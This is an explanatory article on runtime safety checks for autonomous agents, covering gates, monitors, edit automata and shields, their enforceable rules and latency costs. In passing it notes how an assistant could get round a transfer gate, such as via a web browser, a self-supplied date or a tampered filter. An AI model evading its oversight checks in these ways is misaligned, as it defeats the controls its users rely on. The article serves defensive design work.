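# Runtime Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Agents and the Time Their Checks Take

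## Autonomous agents, runtime checks and where the time goes

An autonomous agent is a system that is given a goal and decides how to reach it. Self-driving cars, drones and programs that run on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) can all be autonomous agents. A runtime check tests an agent's action or state while the agent is operating. Some runtime checks come with a safety guarantee, which states that under specified assumptions a particular kind of harm will never happen, or will happen only rarely. Every runtime check takes time, and some agents can spare more than ten thousand times as much of it as others.

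Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses features on which there is some consensus: an autonomous system makes its own decisions, with little human intervention, in surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. It need not be especially intelligent. An assembly-line robot does not qualify, however clever its software, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do.

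### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. They observe, choose an action, carry it out, and observe again.

As a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its cameras and radar observe the road, its software estimates where the pedestrians are and picks a steering angle and a braking force, and the wheels respond. By then the scene has changed, and the next cycle begins. These cycles are short. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) simulated a car at 30 km/h that received a new steering command every 50 milliseconds.

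A user might ask an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account to pay this week's invoices. The assistant's language model reads the request and writes a tool call, which is a structured instruction to another program, such as "search the mailbox for invoices". Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes the next call, perhaps a transfer or an email to confirm it. One complete run, from the request to the last email, is an episode. Each step takes seconds. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

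The car keeps moving while its software computes, but the bank account mostly stays the same in that time. Much of the discussion of speed below depends on this difference.

### Why testing and proof leave a gap

Engineers normally establish that a machine is safe before they release it, by testing it or by proving properties of its design. Both methods are difficult to apply to autonomous agents. Leahy and colleagues point out that agents face too many different situations to test exhaustively, and that failures are so rare that even statistical testing is impractical. Suppose a car should have fewer than one accident per million hours. A million hours is 114 years of non-stop driving for one car. To support the claim at 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about three million hours without an accident, and those cars would be on the road unverified the whole time.

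A proof can cover every possible execution, but only of a model of the system. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* notes that engineers can inspect all executions at design time but only the current one at runtime.

A safety proof made at design time holds only as long as the world resembles the model. The monitor in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) therefore checks whether the surroundings still match the design-time assumptions. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a car that works this way. Engineers first prove, on a model of the traffic, that the car always keeps a safe distance. If another vehicle on the road comes closer than the model allows, the car makes a safe stop.

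Learned components widen the gap because nobody can determine their behaviour exactly at design time. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, proposes leaving the learned part unverified and adding a small program, called an enforcer, that checks its output. For example, if a drone's main software issues a command that would take it outside a virtual fence, the enforcer substitutes a safe command such as hovering. Only the enforcer then needs to be proved correct, which is feasible because it is small.

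Runtime safety guarantees are less developed so far for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing rules, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task. Runtime checks also don't replace safety work before release. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) criticizes most monitoring papers for specifying a local safeguard without connecting it to requirements, simulation and audit.

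### Before, alongside or after the action

A gate is a check that runs before an action takes effect and must allow, block or replace that action. The assistant's gate checks the proposed transfer before the bank receives it, while the assistant waits for the result. The car's gate checks the steering or braking command before it reaches the wheels.

A check can also run alongside the agent, which saves waiting. In OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, checks on user input run this way by default, but the model may already have used its tools by the time one fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends the blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the check, where starting the agent is too costly or risky. A pure monitor raises an alarm but doesn't block any action or determine what to do next. Leahy and colleagues observe that it may detect that a car's brakes have weakened,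 but it cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether.

A check that runs after an action can inspect records and side effects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists debugging, audit and recovery as the uses of such checks, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds isolation, rollback and compensation as ways to deal with the damage. These checks and tools help to the extent that someone can reverse the action. For example, an assistant can delete a draft but cannot unsend an email, and analyzing a car's log cannot undo an injury to a pedestrian.

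### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee combines a property, a set of assumptions and a probability. In symbols, it has the form

P(property holds | assumptions hold) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the largest chance of failure that the guarantee permits. When δ is zero and the model leaves nothing to chance, the property holds always. The property is often a safety property, a rule of the form "this never happens".

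Leahy and colleagues give a sample requirement that contains all the parts: fewer than one accident per million hours of operation, in daylight, on major highways. A requirement that limited lane departures instead of accidents would be far easier to check, but a car can stay in its lane and still hit the vehicle ahead. Without "in daylight", the requirement would also cover nights, for which evidence from daytime driving is little use. However low the permitted accident rate, the requirement doesn't cover a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in town, because the car is no longer on a major highway. This is why Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, want every assurance argument to state explicitly what it does and does not guarantee.

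The probability needs the same care, especially its unit. Ten thousand cars, each driven a thousand hours a year, total ten million hours, so a rate just under one accident per million hours still allows nearly ten accidents a year. For the assistant, the unit might be a single action or a whole episode. If each action has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in an episode of 50 actions is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

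Some rules for the assistant can hold without exception. "No transfer above €500 without the user's approval" is one, provided that every transfer passes through the gate. If the assistant has a web browser with the bank's site open, it may be able to make a transfer that bypasses the gate.

### What "fast" can mean

Check latency is the time from a proposed action to the verdict on it. Throughput is the number of verdicts per second, and it can rise while latency gets worse. The small text classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) takes a median of about 39 milliseconds to scan one tool response on a single processor core. In batches of 32, the time per response falls to about 20 milliseconds, which roughly doubles the throughput. But a full batch takes about 640 milliseconds, and a response inside it may have to wait for the whole batch.

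With suitable hardware and serving software, latency can stay low under load. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports median latencies of 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads from 5 to 50 requests per second, with nine in ten calls finishing within about 61 milliseconds. These figures exclude time spent in the network and the surrounding application.

Reaction delay is the time from an event in the world to the agent's response. In the car, it includes the time needed to capture the camera image, recognise the pedestrian, choose a manoeuvre, check it, and apply the brakes. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in every tenth of a second of delay. If recognition takes 300 milliseconds, cutting the check from 5 milliseconds to 1 hardly shortens the delay.

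The assistant's user cares more about the time per completed task, which also includes retries, waits for approval and attempts that leave the invoices unpaid. Even with very quick checks, this time can be long if the checks keep stopping legitimate payments.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a task takes N steps, the agent needs time a for each, and a gate adds c to each. The task then takes N(a + c), an increase of c/a. A 50-millisecond check on a 5-second step adds 1%, so a twenty-step task takes 101 seconds instead of 100. The same check adds 10% to a half-second step, so the relative delay grows as agents get faster.

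*StepGuard* (2026) reports timings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar chores. Its check took 599.9 milliseconds and ran 4.22 times per task on average. That makes 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time.

A control loop, by contrast, has a fixed period T, and every cycle must satisfy a + c ≤ T. The electric motor drive on which Wabersich and colleagues tested their filter has a period of 150 microseconds, so a 50-millisecond check would last more than 333 cycles. The same check would not fit in the simulated car's loop either, because it would take up the entire steering period.

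| Agent and check | Agent's step or control period | Time for the check | Check relative to step or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor drive, precomputed filter (Wabersich and colleagues) | 150 µs | 28.04 µs at worst | 19% |
| Simulated car steering, filter solved online (Wabersich and colleagues) | 50 ms | 5.95 ms | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 agent, bare safe/unsafe label (Chen and colleagues) | 3.75 s | 0.15 s | 4% |
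| GPT-5.5 agent, verdict with reasons (Chen and colleagues) | 3.75 s | 1.57 s | 42% |

The two checks on the GPT-5.5 agent differ mainly in the length of their output. The quick one produces 3 tokens (word fragments) on average and the slow one 78. A language model generates tokens one after another, so longer output takes more time.

The formula also assumes that the check does not change N or a. That assumption does not hold in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), where the check can send a plan back for the agent to revise. The agent's average step time rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, partly because the agent spent time revising its plans.

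### Averages, worst cases and deadlines

An average delay can hide much longer waits for a few actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines quick fixed rules with a language-model judge that takes 1.2 seconds per call. Only 3.1% of decisions reach the judge, so the average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, but each action that reaches it waits the full 1.2 seconds. Delays were more uneven in *TraceLab* (2026), which measured the overhead around 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median was 0.13 seconds and the 90th percentile 0.24, but the mean was 1.11. One call in a hundred waited 10 seconds or more, possibly for someone to approve a command.

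The mean is the right figure to use in N(a + c), since it gives the correct total. For a machine in motion, the relevant figure is the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the software can take on given hardware. The longest delay measured in a test is not an upper bound, because the next run may be slower. Wabersich and colleagues obtained a bound by solving the filter's optimisation problem in advance, so at runtime the program only has to find which of 127 regions the current situation falls into and evaluate a simple formula. The mean time was between 14.5 and 23.7 microseconds, depending on the tuning, and the bound over all 127 regions was 28.04 microseconds.

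Such bounds matter because some deadlines must never be missed. In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025), a single cycle longer than 250 microseconds causes a fault. *SCOPE* (2020), a paper on industrial plant controllers, warns that missed deadlines can destabilise the control loop or damage the equipment.

When the assistant's check is late, the gate can keep the action blocked, and an invoice usually gets paid a little later. OpenAI advises blocking the action in this way when a review times out for security-testing agents. If the gate withholds the car's braking command, the car carries on towards the crossing, so a late check there needs a safe action to fall back on. de Niza and colleagues reserve part of each cycle for this fallback. If the main software has used up its time C without an answer, the operating system hands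 over to a small verified routine, which needs at most a further time E to issue a default command. They tried this on a drone whose fence check relied on a general-purpose logic solver, for which they never obtained a guaranteed worst-case time. When the solver took too long, the routine made the drone hover, and it stayed inside the fence.

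## Which rules a runtime check can enforce

A runtime check can use only what the agent has done so far and the action the agent now proposes, so it cannot enforce some rules, however fast it runs. It can enforce "never transfer more than €1,000 a day to one recipient", but not "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because when the agent proposes a payment, the check cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow.

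### Bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions an agent takes, for example searching the mailbox, paying an invoice and emailing a confirmation. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point. The theory mostly uses infinite traces because many programs have no planned end. A rule P is the set of traces that comply with it.

The usual definition of a safety property comes from *Defining Liveness* (1985), by Alpern and Schneider, who stated it for sequences of program states. It works the same way for actions. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols, with x≤n for the first n actions of a trace x:

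if x ∉ P, then there is an n such that x≤n followed by y is ∉ P, for every continuation y.

The transfer cap fits this definition. Once €1,001 has gone to one recipient in a day, the violation has happened at an identifiable point, and nothing the assistant does later changes that. The confirmation rule does not fit. If the assistant pays an invoice and then searches the mailbox forever, the trace breaks the rule but has no bad prefix, because a confirmation at any later step would still have satisfied the rule.

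Alpern and Schneider call a rule a liveness property if every finite prefix of a run can be continued so that the run complies. They proved that every rule combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay this invoice exactly once" combines "never pay it twice" with "eventually pay it". A runtime check can often enforce the safety half of such a rule and leave the liveness half to the agent.

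### Monitors that can only stop the agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if all it does is follow a program step by step and stop it just before a violation. Three conditions limit such a mechanism:

- It follows a single run, so the rule must classify each run on its own. "The password has no influence on outgoing emails" fails this condition, because it depends on what the emails would have contained if the password had been different.
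- It has no information about the future. It must therefore reject a prefix that currently breaks the rule, even if later steps could repair it, because the program might end there.
- It must reject a violating run after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a mechanism of this kind can enforce nothing else.

Schneider's mechanism runs a small state machine next to the program. For the rule "no sending after reading a file", the machine has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so if the program tries to send a message, the mechanism stops it. Several such machines can run side by side to enforce all of their rules.

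This kind of enforcement works only for safety properties, and not for all of them. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because a wait that exceeds the limit is a bad prefix, but stopping the program can't prevent the violation because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program does prevent the violation.

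*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. The rule "no login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable, because the mechanism can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. The rule "deliver within three time units of a request" is not enforceable, because the fourth tick completes the violation and the mechanism cannot block it. Moving machines have the same problem, because a car can keep moving after its software is halted.

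A mechanism that can act on its own has more options. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer for real-time systems that can suppress, delay or insert events. It must keep the output compliant throughout a time interval. If such an enforcer could make the delivery itself, it could meet the deadline.

### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It calls a monitor with both powers an edit automaton and sets two requirements for it. Soundness means that the monitor's output obeys the rule. Transparency means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce the transfer cap by blocking every transfer.

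Together, suppression and insertion let a monitor hold an action back and release it later. Under the confirmation rule, suppose the assistant requests a transfer of €80 to a plumber. The monitor stores the request and tells the assistant that the transfer went through. When the assistant then requests the confirmation email, the monitor executes both actions in their original order. If the assistant never requests the email, the money never leaves the account, so the rule still holds.

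If every run eventually ends, this method can enforce any rule that a program can test. The monitor holds back all actions until the sequence so far complies, then releases them. For runs that may go on forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that the method works for renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. A compliant infinite run therefore gives the monitor infinitely many chances to empty its buffer.

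The confirmation rule is a renewal property if one confirmation covers all earlier payments. It stops being one if each payment needs its own. Consider this trace:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

If every payment is eventually confirmed but at least one is always awaiting confirmation, a monitor that holds actions until the sequence so far complies with the rule never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with programs that open and close resources. If the order of separate payments doesn't matter, the monitor can avoid the problem by releasing each payment together with its confirmation.

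Holding actions back delays the program. In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must let each action of a compliant run through before processing the next. When nothing restricts what the program may do, an edit automaton under this requirement enforces exactly the safety properties, just like a monitor that can only stop the program. In this setting, it can therefore enforce more than that monitor only if it is allowed to delay or alter compliant runs.

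This delay is separate from check latency. Even if the monitor examines the transfer in a microsecond, the transfer must wait until the assistant requests the confirmation. That takes a few seconds if the confirmation comes next, and much longer if the assistant handles ten other invoices first. Either wait would be too long for a steering command.

Often the agent also needs the result of the action. If the confirmation email has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant needs the number before it can write the email, but the monitor needs the email before it releases the transfer, so neither can proceed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor similarly cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because there is no reply until the email has gone out. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) builds this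 need into the theory by requiring every action to return a result. Monitors in that model can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some liveness properties.

### Gates on irreversible actions

Agents that send emails and move money take actions that nobody can undo. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce for such agents. The gate decides on each proposed action from the history of executed actions, and it cannot postpone the decision. The paper's transparency requirement is also stricter than in most work on edit automata, because the executed actions must match the agent's proposals after every step as long as those proposals comply.

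Under Ray's theorem, such a gate enforces exactly the safety properties whose good prefixes its memory can recognise. A prefix is good if it contains no irreparable violation. The memory consists of finitely many states, a few registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, for example one for each recipient. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any yes/no questions in its rules, such as whether an email contains personal data.

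One direction of the proof constructs a gate for any safety property whose good prefixes the gate's memory can recognise. For each proposal, the gate checks whether executing it would turn the history into a bad prefix. If so, the gate blocks the proposal and leaves its memory unchanged. Otherwise, it allows the proposal and updates its memory. The gate is sound because the executed history never contains a bad prefix, and a safety property can fail only through a bad prefix. It is also transparent because a compliant trace has no bad prefixes, so the gate never blocks any of its actions.

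For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule even though each of its prefixes could still continue in a compliant way. Paying and then searching the mailbox forever is one such trace. Suppose the agent proposes x to the gate one action at a time. For every step t, some compliant trace agrees with x up to and including step t, and transparency requires the gate to allow step t of that trace. The history and the proposed action are the same in both traces, so the gate must also allow step t of x. The gate therefore allows every step of x, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule.

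It remains to show that the gate's memory recognises the good prefixes. Ray runs the gate on a finite sequence of proposals and rejects the sequence at the first proposal the gate does not allow. Transparency requires the gate to allow every proposal in a good prefix, because a good prefix has a compliant continuation. Soundness requires it to refuse any proposal that would complete a bad prefix. Ray's procedure therefore accepts every good prefix and rejects every bad one.

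Ray's written definition of soundness is too weak for the proof by contradiction. It requires only that the executed trace contain no bad prefix, and x has none. Under a literal reading, even a gate that allows everything would enforce the confirmation rule, because that rule has no bad prefixes. The proof works if soundness means that an infinite executed trace must obey the rule as a whole, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

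Under this definition of soundness, no gate of Ray's kind can enforce the confirmation rule. If the gate blocks a payment or substitutes a different action, it interferes with an assistant that was about to confirm the payment. If it allows the payment, the money is spent and the assistant may never confirm it. Ray shows that choosing at random doesn't help either.

Ray attributes the gap between gates and edit automata to irreversibility, but the 2003 result on monitors that keep in step suggests a more exact explanation. A payment becomes irreversible only when it leaves the account, so a monitor could hold it until then. Step-by-step transparency, however, doesn't allow the monitor to hold it, and once the payment is sent, the monitor can't take it back. If some payments can wait until the evening, a designer could have the monitor hold those and enforce the confirmation rule for them.

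For payments that cannot be delayed, the designer can choose a stricter rule that has bad prefixes. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. The equivalent rule for the assistant is "after a payment, do nothing until you have confirmed it". A gate can enforce this by blocking every other action. However, the assistant can still stop without confirming, and it can no longer look up the plumber's email address between the payment and the confirmation.

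### Can a rule ever fire?

Someone who writes a long set of rules for an agent may want to check in advance whether the rules can ever block anything, because rules that can't probably contain a mistake. Ray shows that no program can decide this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero.

The proof relies on the fact that two such counters are enough to carry out any computation. Given a program for a two-counter machine, Ray constructs a rule set that executes one instruction each time the agent takes a certain action and reports a violation when the program reaches its halt instruction. The rule set can therefore report a violation if and only if the program halts. No general method can decide whether a program halts, so none can decide whether a rule set can ever report a violation. The gate can still enforce these rules at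 runtime, since it executes only one instruction per action.

Basin and colleagues studied the related question of whether a mechanism can enforce a given rule by stopping the system. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete when the rule is written as a finite state machine. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, although the time may grow exponentially. The question is undecidable when the rule is written as a context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

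Ray also identifies a more limited rule language in which a PSPACE algorithm can determine whether a rule set can ever fire. Rules in this language can store values and test whether they are equal, for example to check that the person requesting a file is the one who logged in. They can also use counters that only go up, either a fixed number of global counters or separate counters for each key, such as a recipient. They can compare a counter with a constant but not with another counter. Otherwise a rule could count deposits with one counter and withdrawals with another, and the difference would act as a counter that can go down.

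This language can express spending caps and revoked access. Revoked access needs only a flag that is set when the user withdraws permission, after which the gate blocks every later message.

Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, a total never goes down, so once it passes the €1,000 cap it stays above it. All totals above €1,000 are therefore equivalent, and the analysis only has to count to 1,001. Second, the recipients' counters don't affect one another, so any violation in a run with a thousand recipients must also appear in the actions that concern just one of them, and the analysis can ignore the other 999.

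### The daily transfer cap

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total s for each recipient on each day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v, the gate allows it if s + v ≤ 1,000 and then adds v to s. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves s unchanged.

| Proposed transfer | Total so far for that recipient and day | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
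| €600 to the landlord, Monday | €0 | €600 | Allow |
| €500 to the landlord, Monday | €600 | €1,100 | Block |
| €400 to the landlord, Monday | €600 | €1,000 | Allow |
| €500 to the plumber, Monday | €0 | €500 | Allow |
| €500 to the landlord, Tuesday | €0 | €500 | Allow |

The gate never has to reset a counter, because Tuesday's transfers belong to a new combination. But the date has to come from a clock the assistant cannot influence. If the assistant supplied the date, it could get a new allowance by writing a different one. Ray's language cannot express a cap on net spending, where a refund lowers the total, because the counter would have to go down.

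For rules in this language, the time to check an action grows polynomially with the size of the rule set and of the action. It also grows logarithmically with the number of stored combinations, because the gate has to look up the right one. A balanced search tree needs about 20 comparisons for a million combinations and about 30 for a billion, which takes almost no time next to an agent step of several seconds. Storage grows in proportion to the number of combinations.

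Schneider pointed out that a monitor doesn't need to process steps that would leave its state unchanged, so the gate for the transfer cap can skip mailbox searches. The filter that picks out the transfers must then also be secure, since an agent that could tamper with it could get around the gate.

### What the theory assumes

Schneider's mechanism works only if it receives every relevant action and the program cannot alter the mechanism's memory. The rule against sending messages after reading a file, for example, fails if the program can send messages in a way the rule's author overlooked. Similarly, the assistant can bypass the gate for transfers by making them through its web browser.

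Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to its yes/no questions. This is realistic for the transfer cap, because ordinary software can read the recipient and the amount from the tool call. The rule "Never email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list" is harder to check. Software can look up the recipient on the list, but deciding whether the text contains personal data usually takes a classifier or a language model, and these make mistakes. Running such a model also adds to the time per action given above. Ray analyses such fallible judges separately, with statistical rather than absolute guarantees.

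Finally, the theorem treats a block as a step in which nothing happens. Real blocks take time, and an agent that notices one may try again or look for another way to reach its goal. The transfer cap still holds, because soundness covers every sequence of proposals, including those made in response to a block. But an assistant that keeps proposing the same €500 transfer to the landlord on Monday can spend the rest of the episode on it and leave the other invoices unpaid.

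## Shields: computing the safe actions in advance

Refusing a command doesn't stop a moving car, so the car's gate has to act while there is still time to brake. To work out when that is, engineers need a model of how the car and its surroundings can move. A shield is a gate derived from such a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one for an agent that learns by trial and error.

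### A game against the environment

The computation treats the agent and its environment as two players. In each state, the agent picks an action and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows for it. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, so researchers call this a safety game. A winning strategy works against every outcome the environment could pick, so it also keeps the agent safe when the environment isn't hostile, as with pedestrians or a wet road.

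The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove from W every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.
4. In each state still in W, allow exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write the test in step 2 as an operator:

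CPre(W) = {s : there is an action a such that every outcome of a in s lies in W}.

Each round replaces W with W ∩ CPre(W). The set that remains at the end is the winning region.

Here is a toy model of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a road that may be slippery. It has six states, and only X is unsafe.

| State | Action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A: far from the crossing, slow | Hold speed | C |
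| A | Accelerate | B |
| B: halfway there, fast | Brake | C, or D if the road is slippery |
| B | Hold speed | D |
| C: close to the crossing, slow | Brake | E |
| C | Hold speed | A (the next stretch of road), or X if a pedestrian steps out |
| D: close to the crossing, fast | Brake | E, or X if a pedestrian steps out |
| D | Hold speed | A, or X if a pedestrian steps out |
| E: stopped at the crossing | Wait | E |
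| E | Drive on once the crossing is clear | A |
| X: collision | None | None |

W starts as {A, B, C, D, E}. The first round removes D, because both actions there can end in X. It keeps B, because braking in B leads to C or D, and both were in W when the round began. The second round removes B, because D is no longer in W, and braking in B can lead to D while holding speed always does. The third round removes nothing, because the car can hold speed in A, brake in C and wait in E without leaving W. The winning region is {A, C, E}.

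The shield therefore allows only holding speed in A, only braking in C, and both actions in E. It blocks acceleration in A even though hitting anyone would take two more actions. The car could still slow down in time from B on a dry road, but the agent can't control whether the road is dry.

This shield also makes the car stop at every crossing, because the model doesn't record whether anyone is nearby. If it did, the shield could let the car drive past empty crossings, but the model would need almost twice as many states.

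### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is correctness, which means that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if the model covers everything the environment does. This holds because the agent starts in W, every state in W has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action leads out of W.

The other property is minimal interference, meaning the shield blocks an action only when it has to. A blocked action has some outcome outside W, from which the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. Such an environment would be consistent with the model and with everything the shield has observed, so any shield that is safe in all consistent environments must also block the action.

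The model can be much simpler than the world. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a heated water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. The game has 602 states. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

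The guarantee no longer holds if a pipe bursts and the level changes in a way that the model rules out. It also depends on the shield receiving the current state without delay.

### Experiments with learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule for picking an action in each state, to collect more reward. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. In the second case, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

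Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks. The shielded agents broke none of the rules, even early in training.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits coloured regions in a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Faster than without a shield |
| Robot shares a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Only a shielded agent found the best path |
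| Car learns to drive clockwise around a block | No contact with a wall | 2 s | Faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | Not reported | No change |
| Water tank | As described above | Under 1 s | Same quality of policy, reached sooner |

Part of the speed-up comes from the rankings. When the shield rejects an action, the agent can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one in a single step, and ranking three actions allows up to four updates. In the 15×9 grid, the agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. Shielded agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse path.

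These tasks are small, and in the two grids the model of the environment was exact, so the gains in learning speed may not carry over to larger problems. The absence of violations is better supported because it follows from the proof.

The safety guarantee also applies only to the agent and shield together. An agent that never suffers the consequences of an unsafe action may never learn to avoid it, so if a shield replaces the agent's unsafe actions during training, Alshiekh and colleagues keep it on afterwards. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake and then removed the shield. In most experiments, the agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely than those that had trained without one. This happened even when the agents had received a negative reward for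 every action the shield blocked.

### Where the time goes

Almost all the computation happens before the agent starts. Each round of the removal algorithm examines the model's transitions, and the number of rounds is at most the number of states. With careful bookkeeping, the total work grows in proportion to the number of transitions.

At runtime, the shield only has to look up the current state and check whether the proposed action is on its list. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second for a classical shield written in Python, including the time to simulate the environment. That is less than half a millisecond per query on average, or under 1% of the simulated car's 50-millisecond steering period. The size of the model had little effect on the rate, which was 2,700 queries per second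 with 15 states and 2,200 with about 87,000.

A shield cannot be stored as a table when the agent's inputs are continuous, such as distances from a sensor, because the table would need infinitely many entries. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) handled such inputs with shields that compute an answer at every step. The overhead was 31 to 40 times, although the shields changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

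Their remedy was to identify in advance the inputs for which the agent doesn't need a shield. A sampling method divides the possible inputs into regions and marks those that look safe. A formal verifier then tries to prove that the agent never errs in the marked regions, and the shield runs everywhere the agent hasn't been proven safe. Testing alone would not have identified these regions. The five best agents in a simple navigation task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs that would make each of them collide.

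### When the model is too large

The number of states multiplies with every object the model tracks, a problem researchers call state explosion. If a warehouse has 100 locations, a model of one robot needs 100 states, a model of two needs 10,000, and a model of five needs 10 billion. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield that looked ten steps ahead on a map of similar size to theirs. It took about six hours to compute, even though the computation considered only one opponent at a time. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that a very large table can also slow the agent down at runtime, because each look-up has to search it.

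Online shielding avoids the table by analysing only the states just ahead. In Snake, the player chooses a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield models the positions that both snakes could reach soon after the next crossing and calculates the risk of each direction, so the result is usually ready when the snake arrives. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 such computations for each distance.

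| Steps ahead | Average time | Longest measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Close to 30 | Over 10 s | Minutes |

With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent never lost a training game because of a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield.

The analysis time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no upper bound. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the analysis to finish, as a factory robot can at a junction but a car on a motorway can't. The guarantee is also weaker than the safety game's because it covers only the steps ahead that the shield has analysed. The agent may still reach a state in which every action carries a high risk.

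Dynamic shields handle rules that change at runtime while the model of the machine stays the same. A robot in an unfamiliar building, for example, discovers obstacles as it goes. Covering every combination of 20 possible obstacles would take more than a million shields. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues instead compute one shield per obstacle and combine the shields for the obstacles the robot has found.

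To combine shields, the algorithm first keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another allows only a right turn. The algorithm therefore runs the removal loop again so that the robot never enters such a state. The robot must also treat everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe until it has a new shield that covers its position.

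The advance computation took a few minutes. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. This delay might be acceptable for an agent that takes several seconds per step, like the GPT-5.5 agent, but it is far too long for steering a car.

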